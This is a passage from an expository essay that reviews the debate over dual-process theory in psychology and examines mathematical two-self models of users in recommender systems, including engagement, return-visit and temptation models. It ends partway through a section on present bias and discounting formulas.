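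One of Melnikoff and Bargh's examples, recounted by Nadurak (2021) in *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*, is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, which is wrong. Melnikoff and Bargh noted that people work on the problem intentionally but cannot control the error. The same thinking therefore has a feature from each of dual-process theory's two bundles.

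In an earlier critique, *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), Kruglanski and Gigerenzer observed that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the features always went together, only two of those combinations would occur.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, called this a straw man, since hardly any theory in psychology could meet such a standard. They conceded that earlier writers, themselves included, had caused confusion by publishing long lists of paired features. They also replaced the names System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and distinguished each type's defining features from those that only tend to accompany it.

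| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs automatically once something triggers it; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; lets people reason about imagined situations without confusing them with reality |
| Typical features | Fast, nonconscious, high capacity | Slow, conscious, limited capacity |

Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and use information in mind, as when someone carries a digit in a sum. On this definition, fast deliberate thoughts and slow intuitive ones are unusual but do not refute the theory.

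Evans, Stanovich and three other researchers then replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys et al., 2018). They argued that the theory never needed the features to go together and could rest on a single either-or distinction. In their view, Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a position that current theorists had already rejected.

Melnikoff and Bargh responded in *The Insidious Number Two* by quoting recent passages in which some of the researchers who wrote the reply had themselves described Type 1 processing as at once fast, unconscious and effortless. They also argued that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot predict anything, so a theory built on it alone would not be a theory.

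That is a fair objection to the reply, but it is weaker against the 2013 definition, which does make predictions. If Type 2 processing needs working memory, then making someone remember a string of digits should disrupt it and leave Type 1 processing mostly intact. People with more working memory should also do better on problems that need Type 2 processing, but not on other problems. Experiments have often supported both predictions. Melnikoff and Bargh have a stronger case against the full list of features, because the 2013 definition gives no reason to expect a fast process to also be unintentional.

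The boundary between the types is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Evans and Stanovich write at one point that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, which is different from making none. Nadurak cites several researchers who think that reliance on working memory is a matter of degree, in which case it cannot divide thinking into two types. He proposes sorting individual mental steps, rather than whole processes, by whether the person consciously controls them. For example, a doctor may know without thinking that a class of drugs has many side effects, and then work out deliberately that a new drug belongs to that class, so her conclusion about the new drug comes from both kinds of step.

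If Nadurak is right, a purchase or a tap is usually a mixture too, and a designer has no reason to expect each one to belong to a single type. Logs also record how long a choice took, but not whether the person was aware of it or in control. A commuter who checks a bus time in two seconds does exactly what she meant to do, while someone still scrolling an hour after he meant to go to bed may be making slow choices he has little control over.

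### Whether some answers need deliberation

De Neys uses the word "exclusivity" for the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers. It applies to problems in which intuition and deliberation supposedly favour different answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. According to the traditional theory, everyone intuitively thinks of 10 cents, and the people who answer correctly have stopped to correct that intuition.

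The two-response experiment, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, can test this:

1. The participant reads the problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind. To leave little room for deliberation, researchers usually impose a short deadline, make the participant hold something else in memory, or do both.
2. Immediately afterwards, the participant sees the same problem again, takes as long as she likes and gives a final answer.
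3. The researchers compare the two answers. Someone whose final answer is 5 cents either started with 10 cents and corrected it, or said 5 cents from the beginning.

If only deliberation can produce the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone who ends with 5 cents should have started with a different answer. De Neys reviewed experiments with this and other classic problems and found that people whose final answer was correct had often been correct the first time. People rarely corrected themselves while deliberating. In moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money, people also often gave the supposedly deliberate response straight away.

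Even people who answer wrongly often seem to sense that their answer might be wrong. Researchers compare the original marble problem with a version in which the large tray has 11 red marbles instead of nine, so that both the count and the odds favour it. People who choose the large tray in both versions tend to be slower and less confident in the original, where it is the wrong choice. A few studies have not found this difference. However, researchers have also found it when they limited deliberation, which suggests that the correct odds had some influence on intuition.

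Other studies restrict deliberation and count how many answers change. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,706 people on classic problems in statistical reasoning. De Neys reports that limiting deliberation reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%. He also cites David Rand's (2019) analysis of many experiments on cooperation, in which limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition increased prosocial choices, such as sharing money, by 3.1% on average.

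If correct answers depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen by much more than ten points. The 52% figure does not show exactly how many people had the right intuition, because some may have guessed correctly and some probably deliberated a little anyway. But it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which almost nobody has the right intuition. The older evidence for exclusivity was that people who solve these problems tend to take longer and score higher on ability tests. One would also expect this if able people both deliberate more and have better intuitions.

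Unlike most earlier studies, the experiment by Lawson and colleagues also had a control group who worked at their own pace. Telling people to slow down gave them only a limited advantage over this group. Much of the gap other researchers found between fast and slow thinking may therefore reflect the harm of rushing people. Lawson and colleagues point out that slowing down can help only if the person knows the rule that solves the problem. Someone who has never learned to compare proportions may still choose the large tray after a minute's thought, and be more confident in the choice.

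None of this strictly disproves exclusivity, and De Neys doubts that any experiment could. The theory does not specify how short a deadline, or how hard a memory task, would prevent all deliberation, so whenever someone gives the right answer under pressure, a defender can say the pressure was too weak. Researchers have tried shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks, typically with the same results. De Neys adds that early supporters of exclusivity relied on the same methods, so they can hardly dismiss those methods now.

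The psychologists and philosophers Jason Low, Stephen Butterfill and John Michael defend exclusivity with evidence from another field, the study of how people track other people's beliefs. In a well-known experiment from 1994, three-year-olds watched a character who did not know that an object had moved. When asked where the character would look for it, the children gave the wrong answer but looked at the right place. When the character was mistaken about an object's identity instead of its location, even adults looked in the wrong place, although they could work out the answer in words. Low, Butterfill and Michael conclude that the fast process has limits that the slow one lacks, and so cannot produce all the same answers.

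This is good evidence that at least one fast process cannot do everything that deliberation can. It does not restore the traditional account of the bat-and-ball problem, since a limit on tracking beliefs need not apply to arithmetic. De Neys accepts that people must deliberate when intuition offers no answer, as when most adults multiply 220 by 30 in several steps. But he thinks that practice can turn almost any deliberate answer into an intuitive one. If so, whether an answer is intuitive or deliberate would depend on the person and could change.

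### The switch paradox

Exclusivity also makes it difficult to explain how people know when to deliberate. In the traditional account, System 2 starts running when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. But if only System 2 can produce the deliberate answer, it must already be running for a person to notice that 10 cents conflicts with that answer.

De Neys rejects several explanations of how people switch from System 1 to System 2. If System 2 always runs at low power and monitors for conflicts, it can detect one only when low power is enough to find the right answer, and then the answer did not need much deliberation. A third system that compares the other two would still have to wait for System 2 to finish. If both systems always run at full power, people would waste effort on every trivial choice and would have to wait for the slow answer before they could trust the fast one. The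 only consistent option is that people never switch by themselves, which leaves no explanation for those who do correct a wrong intuition.

His own solution gives up exclusivity. He suggests that intuition can supply both answers, with different strengths, and that people start to deliberate when the strengths are close. If each strength lies between 0 and 1, the uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

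where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation begins when U exceeds some threshold. For illustration, set the threshold at 0.7. A child who has just started fractions might feel drawn to the large tray with a strength of 0.9 and to the small one with 0.3. U is 0.4, so she picks the large tray without further thought. A year later the pull of the small tray is 0.8, U is 0.9, and she stops to think. After much more practice the strengths might be 0.2 and 0.9. U is then 0.3, and she picks the small tray at once.

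While a person deliberates, the strengths of her intuitions change. She may suppress one intuition or find an argument for the other, and she stops when U falls below the threshold. If no intuition comes to mind, both strengths are 0 and U is 1, so she deliberates from the start.

The model explains quick mistakes, quick correct answers and hesitation with one rule, and it avoids the paradox. But nobody can measure the strengths directly, so it is hard to tell whether the model is true. Low, Butterfill and Michael cite an experiment in which young children looked at the right answer but bet everything on the wrong one, with no sign of the uncertainty that should have triggered deliberation. Other critics prefer to drop the two systems. In a 2018 model by Lieder, Shenhav, Musslick and Griffiths, people learn from experience how much mental effort helps in each kind of situation and adjust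 their effort accordingly. This model avoids the paradox because it has no second system to switch on.

In De Neys's model, people deliberate when two options appeal to them about equally, or when nothing appeals much. A shopping site that counted slow purchases double because they seem more considered could therefore learn most from the purchases its customers were least sure about.

### One system or two

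The strongest evidence for two kinds of processing comes from problems in which logic and belief conflict. Evans and Stanovich describe experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Given "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", 71% accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow. Only 56% accepted a valid but hard-to-believe conclusion about vitamin tablets.

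When people have to hurry or hold something in memory, their answers follow logic less and belief more. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the pressure only made the task harder, people would start to guess, and the influence of belief would weaken too. They add that brain scans show different areas active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. People with higher cognitive ability are also better at resisting believable but invalid conclusions, at least when researchers tell them to reason logically.

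Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think one kind of process can explain all this. In their view, people make every judgement by applying an if-then rule, and they fall back on easier rules when they are tired or rushed. They can apply the same rule with or without deliberation. For example, people may bet on the option whose name they recognise without noticing that they are doing so, or they may adopt this as a strategy. It has predicted the winners of men's matches at Wimbledon at least as well as the official rankings. Whether a rule gives good answers depends on how well it suits the situation, regardless of how much thought goes into applying it.

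Evans and Stanovich reply that almost any mental process follows rules in some sense, so the fact that both kinds of judgement follow rules doesn't show that a single mechanism produces them. They are right, but their own evidence is also compatible with a single mechanism, since an easy rule and a hard one could use different brain areas and respond differently to time pressure.

Forst and Glöckner tried to settle the question by comparing precise models of how people chose between two stocks. One was a network model, in which the experts and the stocks are linked points that activate or inhibit each other until the network stabilizes and favors one stock. The time this takes predicts decision time, and the final gap between the stocks predicts the person's confidence. The rival models worked step by step. One weighted each expert's prediction by that expert's track record and added up the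 results, another counted all experts equally, and a third followed the most reliable expert who preferred one stock to the other.

If deliberation were a separate, step-by-step process, the step-by-step models should have fitted more people in the deliberating group, but the researchers found no such shift. Overall, one of two versions of the network model fitted 59% of participants best, while the weighted sum was best for 28% and the simpler rules were best for 13%. Deliberation did improve the choices. The deliberating group picked the stock with the better odds 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the intuitive group.

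People who took more time chose somewhat better, apparently without switching to a different method. But the experiment had only about 60 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest shift in method. It also used one artificial task, with all the information on the screen and no temptations. Forst and Glöckner accept that their result does not rule out a distinct kind of deliberate processing in other situations.

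Even defenders of the theory no longer insist on exactly two systems. Evans and Stanovich think System 1 covers many processes, including emotional responses, well-practised skills and habits, which may have little in common except that they run without control. In 2021 De Neys compared the choice between one-process and two-process models to a choice between religions, because he saw no evidence that could decide it. A designer can leave the question open, because time pressure will affect people's choices either way.

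### Whether the slow system speaks for the person

A designer might still want to treat deliberate choices as the ones that reveal what people really want. Some recommender models do this by representing each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective one. The experiments above cannot justify this approach, because they measure accuracy on problems with right answers. The price of the ball can be worked out with arithmetic, and the better stock bet with probability theory, but there is no comparable way to determine whether someone should watch a comedy or a documentary tonight.

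Rand argues that people in money-sharing experiments share a little more when they have less chance to deliberate, because cooperation is their first impulse and calculation makes them more selfish. Other researchers believe the opposite, that selfishness comes first and generosity requires self-control. If Rand is right, anyone who holds that the slow system reflects a person's real interests must say that those interests lie in keeping the money. Many would rather say that the generous impulse was the better part of the person. More data on response times would not settle this disagreement, which is about what is good for a person or what makes a wish truly that person's own. Philosophers also question whether people have an inner rational self at all.

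Evans and Stanovich, who defend dual-process theory, call it a fallacy to blame intuition for all bad thinking and credit deliberation with all the good. They say that only a whole person can be rational or irrational. A person's ability to recognise faces, for example, can be efficient but not rational. De Neys adds that people often use deliberation to find reasons for what they already wanted. Someone might feel uneasy about a job offer, spend a weekend listing its advantages, and accept it, even though the unease turns out to have been justified.

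There are sensible arguments for giving extra weight to considered choices. Deliberation lets people imagine consequences they would otherwise overlook, and many people want others to hold them to the plans they made calmly. Researchers can also measure whether people regret fast choices more often than slow ones. But deciding that the later judgement counts for more than the earlier one is still a value judgement.

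A better reason for caution about fast choices is the environment in which people make them. This reason holds even if people have neither two systems nor a wiser inner self. Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, where familiar cues are useful guides, from hostile ones. An environment can become hostile when others learn which cues trigger quick responses and exploit them, as advertisers and supermarket planners do. A feed that tests thousands of thumbnails and keeps the ones that get the most taps could do the same without anyone intending it. A tap would then be weak evidence of what the person wants, because the system has selected for things that get taps.

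### What a designer can assume

It is safe to assume that time, attention and practice affect what people choose. The effects in these experiments are mostly modest, and the experiments used puzzles, imaginary stocks and small sums of money, so they are a poor guide to how much a delay or an extra screen would change behaviour in a particular app. A pause is most likely to help when a question has an answer that the user knows how to find and would recognise as right, such as which of two phone contracts costs less over two years.

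Some engineers, like those at the music service, use System 1 and System 2 only as labels. This would cause problems only if they tried to predict the software's behavior from the evidence about humans, or to learn about their users from the software.

A team that wants its recommendations to reflect considered preferences has to choose whose judgement counts, and when. The team behind a podcast app could use listeners' judgement the next day, asking a random sample of them whether they were glad they had listened to an episode. It could then check whether fast taps predict those answers less well than slow ones. If so, it can use the answers to set how much to discount fast taps, without needing to establish which of the two systems produced them. Otherwise, it has no reason to discount fast taps.

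## Two-self models of users in recommender systems

Several researchers have modelled users of recommender systems mathematically as having two parts, one that acts on impulse and one that judges what is worthwhile. In these models, the platform sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together. The models explain precisely how a feed could make people worse off even if the company running it means well. Some of them use the names System 1 and System 2 for the two parts, which raises the question of how much they depend on the disputed theory behind those names.

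### Carrying on after wanting to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents the best-known model. It begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it might be right. The platform in the model is in the host's position. It aims to make its users happy but observes only how much they consume.

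A user in the model sees one item after another, such as posts or short videos. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the user while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one, whether or not she wants it.

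Kleinberg and colleagues call p, the probability that an item appeals to System 1, the "moreishness" of the content. When an item has this appeal, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. She uses System 2 to decide whether to stay only after an item that lacks it. She also uses System 2 to decide whether to open the app, knowing how long she is likely to get stuck there.

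Her session has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, for the same reason that someone who rolls a die until a six comes up needs six rolls on average. Each item brings her v and costs her W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). In the second phase she has had enough, but she stays for as long as impulse keeps the session going. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and sometimes none. Those items bring her nothing and still cost her W each. Adding the two phases gives:

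utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| p | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that gradually raised p would see sessions double in length and would probably consider this a success. But once p rose just above 5/6, its most engaged user would stop using the platform, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility, because sessions keep getting longer until she gives up.

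### What session lengths cannot reveal

Sessions also get longer when the content improves. From the top row of the table, raising q from 0.8 to 5/6 lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6 and increases utility from 5 to 6. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 also lengthens the session to 6 items, but reduces utility to 4. A company whose new ranking formula lengthens sessions from 5 items to 6 cannot tell which change occurred.

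The full record of session lengths is no more help than the average in measuring a user's utility. In the model, a session's length depends on two random waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and swapping q and p doesn't change the distribution of lengths. If v = 4 and W = 1, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives the user a utility of 14, while content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives her 2. In both cases, sessions average six items and have the same distribution of lengths.

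Moreishness and quality may also change together. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach by changing what it shows. Suppose that funnier videos are also harder to stop watching, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, with q and W as in the table. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.90. Sessions average 6 items at the point that is best for the user, and 13.6 at the point a company would choose to maximize session length. On this manifold, longer sessions go with higher utility up to p = 0.5 and with lower utility after that, so some moreishness comes with content that the user is glad to have.

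When the most engaging content is worse for the user than other available content, it must either be more moreish or keep her interested for longer while giving her less value per item. An instructional video series that is longer than necessary is an example of the second case. When W = 1, two videos worth 6 each that teach her what she needs give her a utility of 10. Stretching the same lesson into five videos worth 2 each reduces her utility to 5.

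The padded lesson involves no impulse, so engagement can mislead a platform even about a perfectly consistent person. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also treats engagement and utility as separate quantities, although the user in its model always picks the most useful item on offer. Picking the better of two films leaves the same record whether both are good or both are poor.

There are conditions under which maximising engagement works well. If no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it brings users close to the best utility available. To find out whether it meets these conditions, a platform needs other information, and they suggest several sources:

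- **Intended time.** The platform can ask people how long they meant to stay. A user who wanted 5 items and watched 9 has a p of about 0.8. Closing this gap would be a poor goal in itself, since people who never open the app have no gap.
- **Satisfaction after a session.** If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness.
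- **Number of users.** People with better things to do quit first, so longer sessions among fewer users suggest that p has risen.
- **Design changes.** Autoplay raises p, and a suggested break lowers it. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from design changes depends on what the designer believes a feature does. If many people leave at a suggested break, they may have been staying on impulse, or the break may have annoyed them.

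### Removing the two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues write that they chose the names "system 1" and "system 2" for "evocativeness" and do not rely on the names' psychological connotations. Their model draws more on economists' work about people who reverse their own plans and people with several "selves" than on dual-process psychology.

The two-self model's equations require only that something prolongs the session, with the same probability each time, whether or not the user still gets anything from it. The names of the two selves are therefore labels on a mathematical description of a two-phase session. For example, suppose a viewer with autoplay on has lost the remote. At the end of each episode, including the last one she wanted to see, there is an 80% chance that she still hasn't found it and the next episode starts. She watches four unwanted episodes on average, as the formula gives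 for p = 0.8, though no part of her wants to continue. Someone who stays because friends keep asking for one more episode, or who swipes out of habit, could produce the same numbers.

The warning that a feed built for engagement will become more compulsive depends on p varying with the content. That is an empirical claim that some videos do more than others to keep people watching after they want to stop. If p came only from friends' pressure to stay and was the same for every video, a platform could not raise it by choosing different videos. Ranking by session length would then go wrong only by favouring padded content.

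The sudden departure also requires a user who can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to her, though she doesn't have to know p or q. Suppose instead that she always expects to stop when she has had enough. At p = 0.9, she expects a utility of 5, gets −4, and opens the app again the next day. Her sessions average 14 items and she never quits, so the company gets no warning from falling user numbers. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, since many learn from bad evenings, but slowly.

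Lastly, the model counts only System 2's utility as the user's welfare and leaves out the value items have to System 1. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they take the perspective of the long-run self. If momentary enjoyment also counted, and made each extra item worth as much as the outside activity, the second phase would not reduce utility, which would stay at 5 for every p. Experiments on fast and slow thinking cannot settle whether momentary enjoyment should count.

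The model is theoretical and was not fitted to data. It treats all items as independent draws from the same pool and assumes that the feed doesn't adapt during a session. In a variant where interest fades gradually instead of ending at once, the user behaves similarly, although session length rises and drops several times as p increases.

### Return visits as a signal of utility

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) used return visits to separate value from impulse. They reasoned that people keep returning in the long run to a platform that benefits them, while the effect of a session that was only tempting soon fades. In their model, a user's rate of visits can rise and fall with experience, whereas in the earlier model a user either opens the app or stays away.

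They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at a given moment is

rate = base rate + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

The sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. On average, a session directly triggers a₁ further visits through System 1 and a₂ through System 2. These numbers depend on how well the session's content matches two hidden profiles of the user, one for moreishness and one for utility. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, with b₁ assumed to be larger.

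In most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1. If the unit of time is a day, half of the System 1 effect is gone after about 4 hours and half of the System 2 effect after about 17. Suppose that a session of celebrity gossip has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a session of cookery videos has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each directly triggers half a visit on average. But after the first day, gossip triggers only about 0.04 visits, compared with 0.15 for cookery. With enough such differences in timing, an algorithm can estimate both profiles and then recommend items by the utility profile alone.

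Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of parameter values could have generated a given pattern of visits, and that standard statistical fitting gets closer to those values as data accumulate. The proof relies on an older result that a mixture of exponential curves with different decay rates can be separated in only one way. Among other conditions, the platform must already know the relevant features of each item, and the content must vary enough to reveal the user's tastes.

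A stricter condition is that what a user sees must not depend on when she visited before. A feed such as X's would violate this condition because it relies on her recent likes and replies, which exist only if she visited.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data they generated from the same model. It recovered the two profiles well when the decay rates were far apart and badly when they were equal. Recommending by the estimated utility profile achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by the sum of the two profiles, which stood in for engagement, gave almost half as much once the profiles conflicted even slightly. These tests are a useful check that the algorithm works if people behave as the model assumes, but they provide no evidence that people behave that way.

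The method may also need a lot of data. The test that varied the decay rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from users who behave alike.

### Whether slow decay means value

The proof shows how to separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Interpreting the quick effect as impulse and the slow one as value depends on the psychological assumption about b₁ and b₂, which Agarwal and colleagues justify by saying that people may get bored of sessions that give them no real utility. Without that assumption, the "utility profile" only describes whatever has a lasting effect on visits.

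A visit can have lasting effects that have little to do with value. A man who reads angry comment threads every night and wishes he didn't may keep it up for years, and the method could count his habit as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and they accept that people may keep returning when their long-term goals are not being met. The method could also miss the value of visits that have no lasting effect. A woman who finds a flat through a property site has no reason to come back. Someone following an election count may check the news every ten minutes for good reasons and stop the next morning, and those visits would look like impulse.

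*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) explains the timing of visits without a second self. In its model, visits become more frequent when the utility of what the user saw exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less frequent when it falls short. The user's interest also falls with extended use. A burst of visits followed by a lull might mean that the user enjoyed a series and needed a rest. Under the two-system model, the same pattern would imply that the series was merely moreish.

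Return visits may still be a better signal than session length. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect their method to point in the right direction overall even if the model is only roughly correct. That seems plausible for services that people can easily leave. A platform could check by asking users next-day questions like the podcast app's, and keep the slow component if it predicts the answers better than session length does. Maximising the number of daily users would be riskier, since moreish sessions could also keep bringing people back.

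### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a person chooses rather than how long she stays. Each item has some enrichment, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. She takes the option with the highest score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

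The weight c lies between 0 and 1. The user's options always include something off the platform, which can change what the platform should recommend. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

The options in the following table are based on examples in the paper. The numbers are made up for illustration, with c = 0.25.

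| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, she will still do so when the platform recommends the talk. The best recommendation is the science show, which gives her an enrichment of 6. If the platform also offers the cat videos, she picks those and gets only 2, so the extra option makes her worse off. If she would otherwise revise for an exam, the platform should recommend the talk, because she will ignore it and revise.

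Anwar and colleagues prove that the optimal rule in their model is for the platform to recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will do something else instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the user and the items except the user's current outside option.

The platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation, which Anwar and colleagues do by comparing ratings with choices. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 75% in a film's rating score and 25% in its choice score, with temptation given the remaining weight in each. A film with a rating score of 5 and a choice score of 7 must then have an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If the weights were reversed, the same film would have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4. The data fit both versions equally well. The model rules out the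 second by assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose.

The researchers describe their model as "agnostic" about what enrichment and temptation are. It doesn't require System 1 or System 2, but it does rely on that assumption about ratings, which they defend by saying that rating involves more reflection than choosing. People also use reflection to justify what they already wanted, as De Neys observed, which weakens this defence. A viewer might give a long classic five stars because he thinks he ought to admire it.

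The evidence so far comes from simulations. With 1,000 simulated users, the rule produced more enrichment than four simpler methods. When the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those options.

Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The dataset doesn't record which films users were offered or which they chose, so the researchers simulated both. They also assumed that the ratings measured only enrichment, and they used the fitted model to simulate how viewers would respond to each method. The rule again outperformed the other methods, but no real viewers saw its recommendations.

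Anwar and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by suggesting that users could choose between this recommender and an engagement-based one. They expect users would always choose theirs, because the reflective self would be making the choice. A platform could offer this choice without settling whether there is a reflective self, and if many users picked the engagement feed, that would be evidence against the prediction.

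### What choices could reveal

Each of these models assumes that behaviour has two components and then tries to separate them. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, ask what pattern of choices would show that the components are there. In their theory, a person deliberates with probability α and picks her favourite of the options on offer. Otherwise she picks at random, with some options more likely than others:

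P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (total weight of the options) + α if x is her favourite

The weight w(x) might reflect how familiar or eye-catching an option is. With two options, the random part is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each option's reward is the logarithm of its weight.

If people only chose at random in this way, adding a third option would not change the odds between the first two. Deliberation changes them, because a new option takes a share of the random choices but none of the deliberate ones, unless it is the new favourite. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.2, option x has a weight of 0.1, and three other options have weights of 0.3 each. People choose x 40% of the time in any pair, and 31% of the time among three options, compared with 34% for each of the others. Option x is chosen least often in both cases, but its odds against each of the others rise from 0.67 to 0.92,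 which in this theory marks it as the favourite. Among all four options, the theory predicts that people will choose x most often, 28% of the time, compared with 24% for each of the others.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that a person's choices from every pair and every set of three options are enough to recover α, the weights, and the person's ranking of the options. They also list five conditions that choice data must meet if the formula is correct, so data could refute the theory.

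Even data that met all five conditions would not establish that there are two kinds of thinking. Masatlioglu and Vu offer other readings of the formula. The person may sometimes remember which option is best and otherwise guess, or she may sometimes follow a ranking that someone has recommended to her. The second reading is plausible on a shopping site. If a fifth of purchases happen because customers trust a "top pick" badge on x, the formula identifies x as their true favourite even though the site only recommended it. Pooled data have the same problem, since a fifth of customers might always want x while the others never deliberate.

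The paper also fits the theory to an experiment in which 88 people chose between sums of money at different delays, from 7 Dutch guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks. The theory fitted better than several standard models, including one with twice as many adjustable parameters. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the theory had four adjustable parameters to fit only six choice frequencies. The theory also did well on a variety of other datasets.

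The experiment offered only pairs of options, so the researchers had to assume a deliberate ranking. They chose one that favoured earlier payment, the most common pattern in individual choices. In the fitted model, System 2 therefore always takes the smaller, earlier sum, while System 1 gives the most weight to 10 guilders in seven weeks. In the models of Kleinberg and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, System 2 is the forward-looking one. A designer has to check what "System 2" means in each model before applying a finding from one to another.

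A company could also use a two-system model for its own benefit. Masatlioglu and Vu work out how an online shop should order its products if customers choose this way and a high position makes a product more noticeable and more attractive on reflection. In one example with five products, the shop earns most by listing last the product that customers would otherwise value most. It lists a product with a middling profit first, because that position makes it the deliberate choice too.

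### Fast and slow software

*Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that are parts of the software. Its recommender, DS-Frame, predicts the next item a person will interact with. The Fast System predicts in a single pass through a neural network. The Slow System refines its internal summary of the person's history over several steps before predicting. A small selector sends each case to one of the two systems, within a limit on the whole service's total computation.

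The split exists because some people are harder to predict. Yuan and colleagues tested two existing recommenders and found that a standard measure of ranking accuracy was 21–22% lower for people with long histories than for the rest, and also lower for people with unusual tastes. During training, DS-Frame runs both systems on every case, and the selector learns where the extra steps improve the prediction. The design improved accuracy on five real datasets, with larger gains for harder-to-predict people.

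Yuan and colleagues say dual-process theory inspired DS-Frame, but the design easily passes the removal test, because spending more computation on difficult cases makes sense however people think. DS-Frame also doesn't model users as impulsive or reflective. It may send someone to the Slow System because she has a long history, even if she taps without thinking. Both systems predict the next interaction, so where the Slow System is more accurate, it will also be better at predicting taps that people later regret.

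## Present bias and self-control

Economists more often describe a lapse of self-control as a disagreement between the same person at two different times than as a contest between two parts of a person, as two-self models do. For example, a woman plans on Monday to go to bed early on Thursday, but on Thursday she stays up to watch another episode. Present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now, would explain the change. It is a claim about timing, unlike ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs out with use. Present bias appeals to designers of preference-learning systems because it comes with a formula. In principle, a system could use the formula to infer what people wanted on Monday from what they did on Thursday.

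### Three discounting formulas

Discounting a reward means valuing it less because it comes later. The table applies three discounting formulas to a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, taken from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), and then to the same choice with both payments delayed by 30 days. The amounts in the table show what each option is worth to the person at the time of choosing.

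| Formula | Weight on a reward t days away | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.99) | δᵗ | 100 or 108.9 | 74.0 or 80.6 |
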